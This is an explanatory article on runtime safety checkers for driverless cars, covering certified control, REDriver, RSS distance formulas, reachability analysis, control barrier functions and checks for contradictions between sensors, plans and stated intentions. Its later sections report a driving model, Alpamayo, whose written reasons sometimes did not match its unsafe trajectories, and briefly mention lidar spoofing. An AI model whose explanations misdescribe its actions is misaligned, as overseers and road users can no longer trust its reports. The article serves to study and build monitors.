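One false alarm in 28 hours might be tolerable if the car only slowed a little, but it would be dangerous if the car braked hard on a motorway. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would have more than a thousand needless interventions daily. To reduce that to about one a day, the checker would have to wrongly reject no more than one safe action in a billion.

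The calculation treats every false rejection as a separate event, but a cloud of steam that looked like a wall might cause twenty in a row. A given error rate could therefore produce fewer but longer interventions. Waiting for several rejections before acting would also help less, because the steam would still be there at the next check.

### Three demands on one monitor

Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a driverless car cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for a proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents harm across a wide range of ordinary conditions. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real dangers. They could instead give it better perception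 software, but that software might become too complex to verify.

A very simple monitor might count the lidar pulses that return from within the car's stopping distance and brake if there are too many. Snowflakes reflect pulses too, so a low limit would make the car brake on an empty road when it snows. A limit high enough to ignore the snow could make the monitor miss a motorcycle, which might reflect fewer than a tenth of the pulses. Software that distinguishes snow from solid objects would solve the problem, but the monitor's safety would depend on that more complicated software.

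Existing systems involve different compromises. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and rarely intervenes, but it may brake too late to avoid a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, can avoid unnecessary interventions and still respond to danger in time when it uses the car's full perception software, but that software is too complex to verify.

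The argument is persuasive but not a mathematical proof. Jackson and colleagues write that meeting the three demands together "seems" to require complex perception, and a better sensor could reduce the conflict. They also accept that a monitor that doesn't fully meet one demand can be useful, as Volvo's emergency braking would probably have been in Tempe.

### Making the doer supply the evidence

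The proposed solution, certified control, uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is correct. The complex controller has to find evidence that its proposed action is safe and send it to the monitor in a certificate. The monitor only has to check this evidence.

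The certificate contains the proposed action, some of the original sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot alter or invent them.

To show that the road ahead is clear, the controller selects lidar points that cover the lane. Each point is good evidence because the laser pulse must have reached it without hitting anything on the way. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points reach the edges of the lane and the required height, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

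Suppose the largest permitted gap between points is 20 centimetres in both directions. An upright box 30 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres tall could not fit between the points, so if it were within the stopping distance, at least one pulse would hit it and return a point closer than that distance. The monitor has found no point that close, so there is no such box. Jackson and colleagues proved the general version of this argument and checked it with an automatic theorem prover for up to 100 points.

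This lets the controller use unverified software to filter out snow. The controller leaves the points it attributes to snowflakes out of the certificate, and enough points usually remain to cover the lane. If it mistakes a branch for snow and leaves out those points too, the monitor rejects the certificate because it has a gap where the branch is.

The researchers tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti was falling but the way ahead was clear. When the researchers deliberately made the controller filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification.

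Lane markings were harder to check. The monitor tested whether the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from real cars, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which corrected itself within a few seconds each time. But the monitor also rejected correct lines when the paint was badly faded or hidden by queuing cars. Each check took an average of 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

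Another version also used lidar to check that the lane lines lay on the ground. A Tesla had nearly driven into a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. The researchers imitated this by raising one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a normal line to the camera, and the monitor rejected it.

### What a certificate cannot prove

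The lidar certificate rules out only objects that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height, so a thin pole could still be in the lane. It also contains no information about what an object is. A paper bag and a rock of the same size would leave the same gap, and the car would brake for either. Even when the lane is empty, a child could be about to run into it.

A signature proves that a reading came from the lidar, but not that the reading is true. If an attacker's laser erased a pedestrian's echoes, the missing points would probably leave a gap and the monitor would reject the certificate. If the laser replaced them with false echoes from further away, the lidar would sign those too, and the certificate could pass. Jackson and colleagues therefore keep the sensors in the trusted base. Their lidar experiment did not yet include signatures.

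The controller must also justify its action in a form that a small program can check, which a network that outputs only steering commands cannot do. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate, the car will stop even when the road is clear. The researchers consider this generally reasonable but admit it is a problem when stopping is risky.

### Repairing a plan instead of rejecting it

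*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is a program that sits between a car's planning and control software. It compares each planned trajectory with a set of traffic rules and changes the trajectory if it is likely to break one. For example, if a car plans to stop half a metre past a stop line, the program can make it stop slightly earlier, without an emergency stop.

REDriver uses rules written in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for describing how quantities change over time. One rule is roughly that if the light is red and a car that isn't turning right is within two metres of the stop line, its speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds. REDriver scores how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the score is the smallest value of 90 − v along the trajectory, where v is the planned speed. A trajectory whose top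 speed is 85 km/h scores 5, and a score of zero or less counts as a violation.

In an example from the paper, a car approaches a light that is about to turn red, and its plan would take it 0.75 metres past the stop line after eight seconds. REDriver finds the first moment when the score falls below a chosen threshold of 10, which is at six seconds, when the car would be 8.15 metres from the line and the score is 6.15. It then calculates how much the score would change if each quantity changed slightly. For the distance to the line, this gradient is 0.5, so the correction is (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. REDriver moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by that distance and passes the new trajectory to the control software.

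Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system. They chose situations in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic law, so the results do not show how often it breaks the law in ordinary driving. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which the vehicle obeyed the rules for traffic lights.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver at its best threshold | REDriver at a threshold of 1.0 |
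|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction with heavy traffic | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and always less than 12. However, the results depended heavily on the threshold. At the single-direction junction, when the threshold was raised from 0.9 to 1.0, the share of trajectories that REDriver changed rose from about 4% to 43%, and compliance fell sharply. Many good trajectories score about 1, so REDriver was correcting plans that had nothing wrong with them. At the T-junction, some repairs had no effect because Apollo sometimes issued its own stop command to avoid a crash, and that command takes priority over the trajectory.

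Repair also introduces a risk that rejection does not. At two of the junctions, Apollo broke the rules by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver corrected this by making the car go. A checker that can only slow or stop the car may cause a rear-end collision, but it won't send the car into a junction. A checker that can make the car go could do so while a pedestrian is crossing, if the perception software has missed the pedestrian.

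REDriver offers little protection against that kind of error, because it assumes the sensor data are accurate and uses the driving system's own predictions of what other road users will do. It also changes one part of a trajectory without modelling how position, speed and steering affect each other, so the car may be unable to follow the new trajectory exactly. A separate checker could test each repaired trajectory before the car follows it.

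## How does a checker decide that a movement is physically safe?

REDriver judges a trajectory against the driving system's own forecast of what other road users will do. A separate checker has to allow for errors in that forecast, because the car ahead may brake hard instead of keeping its speed. The checker must therefore calculate how much room is enough, such as the 50 metres in the lorry example. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this with formulas for minimum distances. Reachability analysis computes everywhere that other road users could go, and control barrier functions limit how fast a car may use up its safety margin.

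### A formula for the gap to the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, which road tests would need about 30 billion miles to show. They turned instead to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is one interpretation of that duty, written as mathematics. It has five rules:

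1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, imagine one car following another in a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, just as the rear car is accelerating. The rear car needs a gap that is long enough even then. The formula for it uses these quantities:

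- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car will accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

During the response time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from speed v stops in v²/(2b), so the rear car then needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). Meanwhile the front car moves forward v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The required gap is therefore

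d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. It is enough to compare where the cars stop. The rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds are equal the gap only shrinks until both are stationary.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while it responds and 57.8 metres while it brakes, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the required gap is about 43 metres. The table shows how the gap changes when one assumption is varied and the traffic stays the same.

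| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 63 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

The formula is simple and certain, but its result depends on the assumed values. A developer who assumes stronger brakes can almost halve the gap, which may then be too short on a wet road. The rear car also can't know how well the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that assuming the worst would make normal traffic impossible, and argue that regulators should choose reasonable values. The references in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) include attempts to calibrate the values on recordings of ordinary driving.

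IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, covers such assumptions for safety models in general, whether or not they use the RSS formulas. For a set of common driving situations, it lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a model has to put reasonable limits on, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, how fast a hidden vehicle might be going and how long another driver might take to respond. The standard does not set the limits themselves, so one developer could assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both could still follow it. A regulator could at least ask each developer for the value and the reason for it.

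### From one lane to a whole road

When the gap falls below d, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The gap is exactly long enough for this response when it becomes unsafe, so the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

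RSS applies its rules to one pair of road users at a time. If twenty vehicles are nearby, the car calculates twenty limits on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This works because no rule makes a car speed up for a vehicle behind it. If one did, the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the vehicle ahead at the same time.

Cars that drive side by side have no gap along the road, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the one that became too short last determines the response. If a car drifts towards its neighbour, it has to stop drifting, while the neighbour only has to avoid moving closer. At junctions, RSS also takes into account which route has priority. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake if another vehicle is stuck in the junction and there is room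 to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by hand that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the RSS rules. Computer-checked proofs came later. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the basic RSS problems. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars do not collide under the RSS rules for movement along a lane. It also converted the proven model into code, in a way that preserves the proof, to compare it with simulated cars. The proof doesn't show that a real car's brakes or sensors meet its assumptions.

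### Everywhere other road users could lawfully go

Reachability analysis starts from similar limits on acceleration and braking, but it calculates the areas a vehicle could reach instead of a single distance. If a car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it must be between 11 and 16.5 metres further on after one second, and between 14 and 36 metres after two. A full calculation includes steering and widens the area to cover errors in measuring the car's position and speed. The checker does the same for everyone nearby.

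The areas soon become so large that they would block the whole road, so the checker leaves out movements that traffic law forbids. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting standard "legal safety". A car that meets it never causes an accident, whatever other people do within the traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried an earlier version in test drives. In the later version, each check has four steps:

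1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker computes the area that each road user could lawfully occupy at every moment over the next few seconds.
3. It looks for a way out that begins along the proposed trajectory, then brakes or swerves, and stays clear of all those areas. The way out has to end in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill outside a junction.
4. If the checker finds a way out, the car follows the proposal until the next check. If not, the car takes the way out from the previous check.

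The earlier escape route is still safe because the checker allowed for every lawful movement when computing it. The car therefore always has a tested escape route and rarely has to use it, so the planner can drive fairly boldly.

### What happened in the tests

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek's doctoral thesis (2020), describes 127 test drives with a BMW. For safety, the researchers simulated the other moving cars and used a foam dummy as the pedestrian. In one test, a simulated car cut in from the next lane and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at about 50 km/h, braked in time. When the researchers also allowed it to use the shoulder, it swerved onto the shoulder instead. In other tests, the planner generated random trajectories, and the checker still kept the car from hitting anything.

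Pek also recorded three difficult situations in real traffic in and around Munich and replayed them with the checker in control of a simulated car. One was a left turn across oncoming traffic. The planner's trajectory would have taken the car into the junction before a cyclist had passed. The checker could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so the car waited and turned as soon as the cyclist had gone by. Pek then replaced the planner with one that ignored all other traffic. The car still made the turn safely, but it braked at up to 6 m/s² because the checker intervened so often.

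These tests are good evidence that the checker can contain a very bad planner. They are weaker evidence of how often it would interrupt a good one, so Pek also used four manual drives of a 17-kilometre route through Munich's suburbs. Afterwards, the checker tested whether keeping the driver's current steering and acceleration for six seconds would have been safe. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

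Pek judged 47 of those failures justified. In 26 the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. The other 54 were false alarms. Most of these occurred because the checker did not yet account for right-of-way rules, and about a quarter because the software that searches for a way out failed for reasons Pek could not find.

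One false alarm in every 114 checks would be far too many if each made the car brake hard. The problem is smaller than that rate suggests, because several failed checks in a row can belong to one event and the car returns to its planner's trajectory as soon as a check succeeds. Still, the rate seems at odds with the claim in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, TUM's announcement of the study, that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. Scimex, a science news service, notes that BMW also helped pay for the research.

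In a driving simulator, 31 participants used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, with and without a simplified version of the checker. They felt significantly safer with the checker in four of five dangerous situations. But only the version with the checker received information about cars cutting in, which may explain much of the difference.

### A margin that the car may use up only slowly

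With a control barrier function, engineers express the safety margin as a single number, h. It is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of the safety envelope and negative outside it. For a car that follows another, a simple choice is

h = gap − T·v,

where v is the following car's speed and T is the headway, the time it should take to cover the gap. The checker then accepts only control actions that satisfy

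dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The left side is how fast the margin is changing. The right side is the fastest loss the checker allows, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. When h is large, the car may close the gap quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted loss also approaches zero, so a car that starts with a positive margin never loses all of it.

Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead at a steady 15 m/s. With a headway of 1.8 seconds and α = 0.5 per second, h = 40 − 1.8 × 20 = 4 metres, so the margin may shrink by no more than 2 metres a second. The gap is already closing at 5 metres a second. If the car accelerates at a rate u, the margin changes by −5 − 1.8u metres a second. The condition is therefore

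−5 − 1.8u ≥ −2, which gives u ≤ −1.67 m/s².

If the planner proposes to hold the car's speed (u = 0), the checker replaces that command with the closest permitted value, the u that minimizes (u − u_proposed)². Here that is −1.67 m/s², so the car slows gently. If the planner had proposed to brake at 3 m/s², the checker would not have changed the command.

The result again depends on the chosen values. With α = 1, the car would have to slow at only 0.56 m/s², and with α = 2 it could even accelerate. The choice of h matters more. If the object 40 metres ahead were stationary, the same condition would require braking at 10 m/s², which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road, even though steady braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in time. On a wet road the car could not brake hard enough to satisfy the condition, and the guarantee would fail. Engineers therefore have to show that the car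 can meet the condition from every state in which h is positive. One way is to include the braking distance in h, for example by subtracting the RSS distance from the gap.

### One situation, different answers

The table compares all three methods on the last example, in which the proposed movement is to hold a speed of 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. For RSS, the response time and the other values are the same as before. For reachability, the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s².

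| Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | Own car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | The required gap is 54 m, so the car must be braking within 0.5 s |
| RSS | Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | The required gap is 35 m, so the car may hold its speed |
| Reachability | Own car can brake at 6 m/s² | A way out remains for about 1 s, so the car may hold its speed until the next check |
| Control barrier function | Headway of 1.8 s and α = 0.5 | The car must slow at 1.67 m/s² or more |

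Changing one RSS assumption makes more difference here than changing the method, so an engineer who wants to know how cautious a checker is should check its assumed values first.

These methods guarantee different things. RSS guarantees that the car will not be responsible for a collision, as long as RSS's assumptions hold and the car responds as the rules require. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) credits both RSS and earlier reachability methods with ruling out collisions that the car would cause in the next second or two. Pek's version extends this guarantee indefinitely, because each way out must end in a state where the car can stay safe. A control barrier function guarantees only that h stays positive, so its usefulness depends on how well h represents the danger.

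RSS needs very little computing, only a few lines of arithmetic for each pair of road users. A control barrier function usually needs one small optimisation per check, though the one in the example needs only a division. Reachability needs much more computing. In Pek's drives, predicting other people's movements took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and finding a way out took another 16.1. Together these would fit into the 50 milliseconds available to a planner that updates 20 times a second, but safety depends on the slowest case, which the average doesn't show. Pek has described existing methods of this kind as too slow for such planners.

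The computing load also rises with the number of people and vehicles nearby, so a checker could run out of time at busy junctions, where the check matters most. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff first compute a rough and very cautious answer, then refine it if there is time. If time runs out, the car still has an answer, though it may slow down unnecessarily. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff (2021) calculate the escape manoeuvre as a convex optimisation problem. Computers can solve such problems quickly because the search can't get stuck on an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

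### What the checker has to know about the scene

All three methods need the position and speed of other road users, and errors in these measurements can easily reverse a decision. If the car in the example measures the speed ahead as 20 m/s instead of 15, the RSS gap with the stronger brakes falls from 35 to 24 metres. The barrier function would let the car accelerate at 1.1 m/s² when it should be slowing.

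Reachability handles such errors best because it can include every position and speed that the measurements allow. This also makes it more cautious, as the 18 interventions for uncertain data show. But no method can leave room for a person the sensors have not detected. A wrong label can also do harm. RSS allows for a standing pedestrian to walk off in any direction, but it assumes that a vehicle will follow its route. In Tempe, Uber's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, so an RSS check that used those labels would probably have left too little room for her to keep crossing.

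Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. If the systems fail independently, engineers can test each one separately and multiply the failure rates, which takes far less data than testing the combination. The experiments with separately written programs described earlier give reason to doubt that the failures would be independent, because separate designs often fail on the same hard cases.

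### Trajectories from neural networks

All three methods use only the planner's output, not its internal workings, so they can check a trajectory from a neural network as easily as one from ordinary code. Pek tested his checker in simulation with planners that used machine learning and reports that the car drove only safe trajectories.

Newer planners can also output written reasons for the movements they plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs movements. Alpamayo produces a short written reason along with a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers collected 150 of these pairs from simulated drives and judged 100 of the reasons reliable, but nine of the trajectories paired with those 100 reasons were unsafe.

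In two of the nine, the trajectory did what the written reason described, as did five of the 15 unsafe trajectories in a separate set from hazardous scenes. A check that only compares the plan with its explanation would accept all seven, so such a model also needs a check on distances and speeds. Yu and colleagues did not test such a check. It would also need a list of the objects around the car. A model that outputs only words and a trajectory does not supply that list, so the checker would need its own perception software.

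### When other people break the rules

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to show that no car could guarantee complete safety without staying parked. Any practical checker therefore has to assume that people will not do certain things, even though they sometimes do.

Pek told Inverse, an online magazine, "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety." The guarantee doesn't cover someone who deliberately drives into oncoming traffic, and it doesn't automatically cover ordinary carelessness. In one of Pek's recorded scenes, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then steps into the road. The checker would normally have ignored this possibility, because Pek's rules treat crossing in front of a passing car as illegal. The simulated car slowed down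 and let him cross because the researchers had removed that rule for this pedestrian in advance.

Pek suggests that separate software could decide when to drop a rule, for instance when a pedestrian seems distracted. This is a sensible addition, but the car's safety would then depend on a prediction about that person, which the method was meant to avoid. The alternative is to assume that any pedestrian might step out at any time. Since people can change direction almost instantly, the car would then have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

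The fifth rule of RSS partly answers this. If another road user does not respond properly, the car must brake or swerve to avoid the collision, if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The rule helps when there is still room to act, but it does not require the car to slow down beforehand in case someone breaks the law.

### People the car cannot see

A checker cannot calculate the distance to a child hidden behind a parked van, but it can assume that someone may be there and limit the car's speed. If a child could appear 8 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it must be travelling at about 26 km/h or less to stop in time.

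If cars had to assume the worst behind every obstacle, traffic would again come to a halt. A car could never join a main road beside a building, for example, because a hidden vehicle might be approaching at any speed. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, and that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly run out. A child in Santa Monica did suddenly run out, and a checker using this assumption might have found nothing wrong with the Waymo's speed of 17 mph. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the assumed speeds to vary with the place and conditions, so a regulator could require cars to expect running children near a school in the morning.

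Pek's checker treats the edge of the sensors' view similarly, by adding imaginary vehicles there. This protects the car from traffic that is about to come into view, but makes the car drive somewhat slower where its sensors can't see far.

### Blame is not the same as safety

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may keep to its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake. If there isn't room and the car hits the pedestrian, the car is not responsible. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* describes RSS as an attempt to prevent only the accidents for which the car would be blamed.

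The reply is that under a useful set of rules, a car that follows them is never to blame, and at least one party is to blame for every accident. Without the second requirement, a developer could write rules that prevent nothing. If everyone followed rules that met both requirements, there would be no accidents. This reply is strong for simple traffic, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it fails when objects are hidden. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle without having broken any rule. The driver who swerved broke a rule but was not in the collision.

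Where blame begins is also partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The same question arises in law when a machine is compared with a competent and careful driver.

Engineers who want to prevent injuries can use stricter values than a court would need to assign blame. At the crossing, they could make the car slow down whenever someone is standing at the kerb, even on a green light. The car would lose a few seconds each time, and drivers behind it would have to get used to this.

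## How can a system notice that its perceptions, plans and actions contradict one another?

A safe-distance formula assumes that the positions and speeds it receives are correct. It would not have kept the Waymo in San Antonio out of the flooded road, but comparing the software's plan with its own warning about the water might have. Software can make such a comparison without knowing the right answer, as long as it has two pieces of information that cannot both be right. A driverless car has at least five places to look for such pairs.

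| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| Two sensors | The camera software reports an empty lane, but the lidar measures something solid 18 metres ahead |
| One moment and the next | A pedestrian disappears from the list of objects within a tenth of a second |
| A perception and common knowledge | The car reads a speed limit of 85 mph on a city street |
| A stated intention and the planned path | The driving model writes that it will stop, but its trajectory keeps going |
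| Two controllers | The planner steers left around a cyclist while the lane-keeping software steers right |

### Sensors and moments

Before software can compare two sensors' readings, it has to convert them to the same position and time. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so readings from two accurate sensors will differ if one is 50 milliseconds older. After this conversion, the software compares the remaining difference with the sensors' normal errors.

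Suppose the lidar puts an object at 18 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the camera software puts it at 21 metres with a typical error of 1.5 metres. The combined error is √(0.1² + 1.5²), or about 1.5 metres. The 3-metre gap is only twice that, so a gap this large will happen fairly often by chance. But if a radar with a typical error of 0.3 metres also gave 21 metres, the gap between radar and lidar would be more than nine times their combined error, so either one of them is wrong or they have measured different objects.

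A sensor that detects nothing is harder to interpret. If a lidar detects a person 20 metres away at noon and a camera does not, the two contradict each other. On an unlit road at night they may not, because the camera might miss a person who is there. The check therefore needs an estimate of what each sensor can detect in the current conditions.

The software compares one moment with the next by predicting where each object can have moved. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the next reading puts them two metres away, or leaves them out, something is wrong unless the software can find an explanation, such as a van that now hides them. Until it finds one, it should keep the person on its list. Uber's software in Tempe did keep the woman on its list, but threw away her earlier positions. If the software keeps objects for too long, however,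 the car may wait for a person who was never there.

Successive plans can contradict each other too. A planner might alternate ten times a second between passing a parked van and stopping behind it. Each plan is sensible on its own, but a car that follows half of each will neither pass the van nor stop behind it.

### What everyone knows about streets

A person who misreads a 35 mph sign as 85 will probably realise that 85 is too high for a city. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) proposes writing this kind of knowledge as logical rules for a car. Such a rule would reject 85, but it would accept a misreading of 45, because 45 is a believable limit for a city street.

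Leilani Gilpin, then a doctoral student at MIT, developed a more general version called a reasonableness monitor. It compares the output of one part of a machine with rules and common knowledge, then gives a verdict and a reason. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, uses the example of perception software that reports a wall crossing the street. The monitor handles it in four steps:

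1. It splits the sentence into an actor (the wall), an action (cross) and an object (the street).
2. It looks up the actor in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts.
3. It matches the action to a basic type, in this case "move", whose rule is that the actor must be alive or something must propel it.
4. A wall is not alive and nothing in the sentence propels it, so the monitor judges the report unreasonable and gives that as the reason.

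By the same rule, a tree hitting a car in a storm is reasonable, because a storm can move a tree. The monitor checks vehicle plans against rules from a driving handbook. For example, it rejects a plan to go at a yellow light, because yellow means stop if it is safe.

*A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) tested the monitor on 100 written descriptions, half of them unreasonable, and it classified 82 correctly. It also classified all 24 vehicle plans correctly, but these were just the possible combinations of four traffic light states, three movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin and Kagal say that a perfect score is unsurprising with so few combinations. They also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 of the explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. This shows that the explanations are readable, but a convincing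 explanation can accompany a wrong verdict.

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes a larger test, which used 18,538 labelled objects from real drives in the nuScenes data set. Gilpin scrambled about half of them by swapping the label or changing the object's size. In one case a pedestrian was relabelled as a traffic cone, and the monitor flagged it as too tall for a cone. Separate monitors classified 85.6% of the objects correctly. Adding a program that weighed the monitors' reasons against each other and gave priority to possible dangers raised the figure to 93.5%, with 4.8% false alarms and 1.7% missed errors.

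If those percentages refer to all the objects, as they seem to, about one in ten of the objects that Gilpin had left unchanged set off a false alarm. One of her sample scenes contains 69 objects, so at that rate it would produce six or seven false alarms even if every label were correct. Some would come from things that are unusual but real, such as a wall crossing a street on the back of a lorry.

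Rules of this kind cover only what somebody thought to write down. Language models contain far more everyday knowledge, and *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attempt to use one as the monitor. The prompt listed what the car had observed and included three questions about each object: whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. When the list included a green balloon, which few programmers would have written a rule about, the model classified the scene as an anomaly and generated the explanation that the car might mistake the balloon for a green light and drive forward when it should stop. But the model worked from a list of objects in words, so it could not have warned about a balloon that the perception software had missed or had already listed as a traffic light.

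### What nearby drivers reveal

Other drivers may have seen something that the car's cameras missed. If traffic is streaming across a junction from the side, the light facing the car is almost certainly red. If several cars ahead change lanes at the same place and there is no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the road.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns these two inferences into logical rules. The software classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing and looks for two or more that do the same thing close together within 20 seconds. When the group's behaviour contradicts the car's reading of the traffic light or the road, the software replaces that reading.

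In the CARLA driving simulator, the rules improved recognition of red lights in all eight recordings in the main test. Accuracy rose from 48% to 85% in one recording, but only from 35% to 41% in another. The original detector was very weak, though, and was wrong more often than right in five of the recordings. The rules were right about 70% to 95% of the time, so they would probably make a good detector worse if they always overruled it. The tests of the rules also left out the first few frames after a light turned green, because a group needs time to form.

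The combined system scored 100% on stopped vehicles blocking the road, but every frame contained an obstruction and a group of cars changing lanes, so a program that always answered "obstruction" would have scored the same. A later test with animals on the road is more informative. The detector had not been trained on animals and missed all of them. With the rules, which ran only when the detector's output was very uncertain, the system found 29% of the positive cases in one simulated town and 33% in the other.

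Changing a traffic light reading from red to green is riskier than changing it from green to red. If the rules wrongly change green to red, the car waits for no reason, but if they wrongly change red to green, perhaps because three drivers in a row have run the light, the car enters the junction on red. A carmaker could use other drivers' behaviour only as a reason to stop, though the system would lose some accuracy.

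### When a model's words and path disagree

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 write out a reason for each trajectory. Software can compare the two and detect a disagreement before the car follows the trajectory. This comparison was impossible with older software.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) and the model's written plan is to stop at a line 15 metres ahead. Braking at a steady 3 m/s² takes 8²/(2 × 3) = 10.7 metres, so the car must start braking within about half a second. If the planned trajectory keeps the car at 8 m/s for one more second, it will be only 7 metres from the line when it begins to brake. It would cross the line at about 17 km/h and stop 3.7 metres beyond it, which contradicts the written plan.

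The result depends on the assumed braking rate, since the car could still stop at the line if it braked at 4.6 m/s². But Alpamayo's trajectories are long enough to include the whole stop, so a check can find where the planned speed reaches zero and compare that point with the line.

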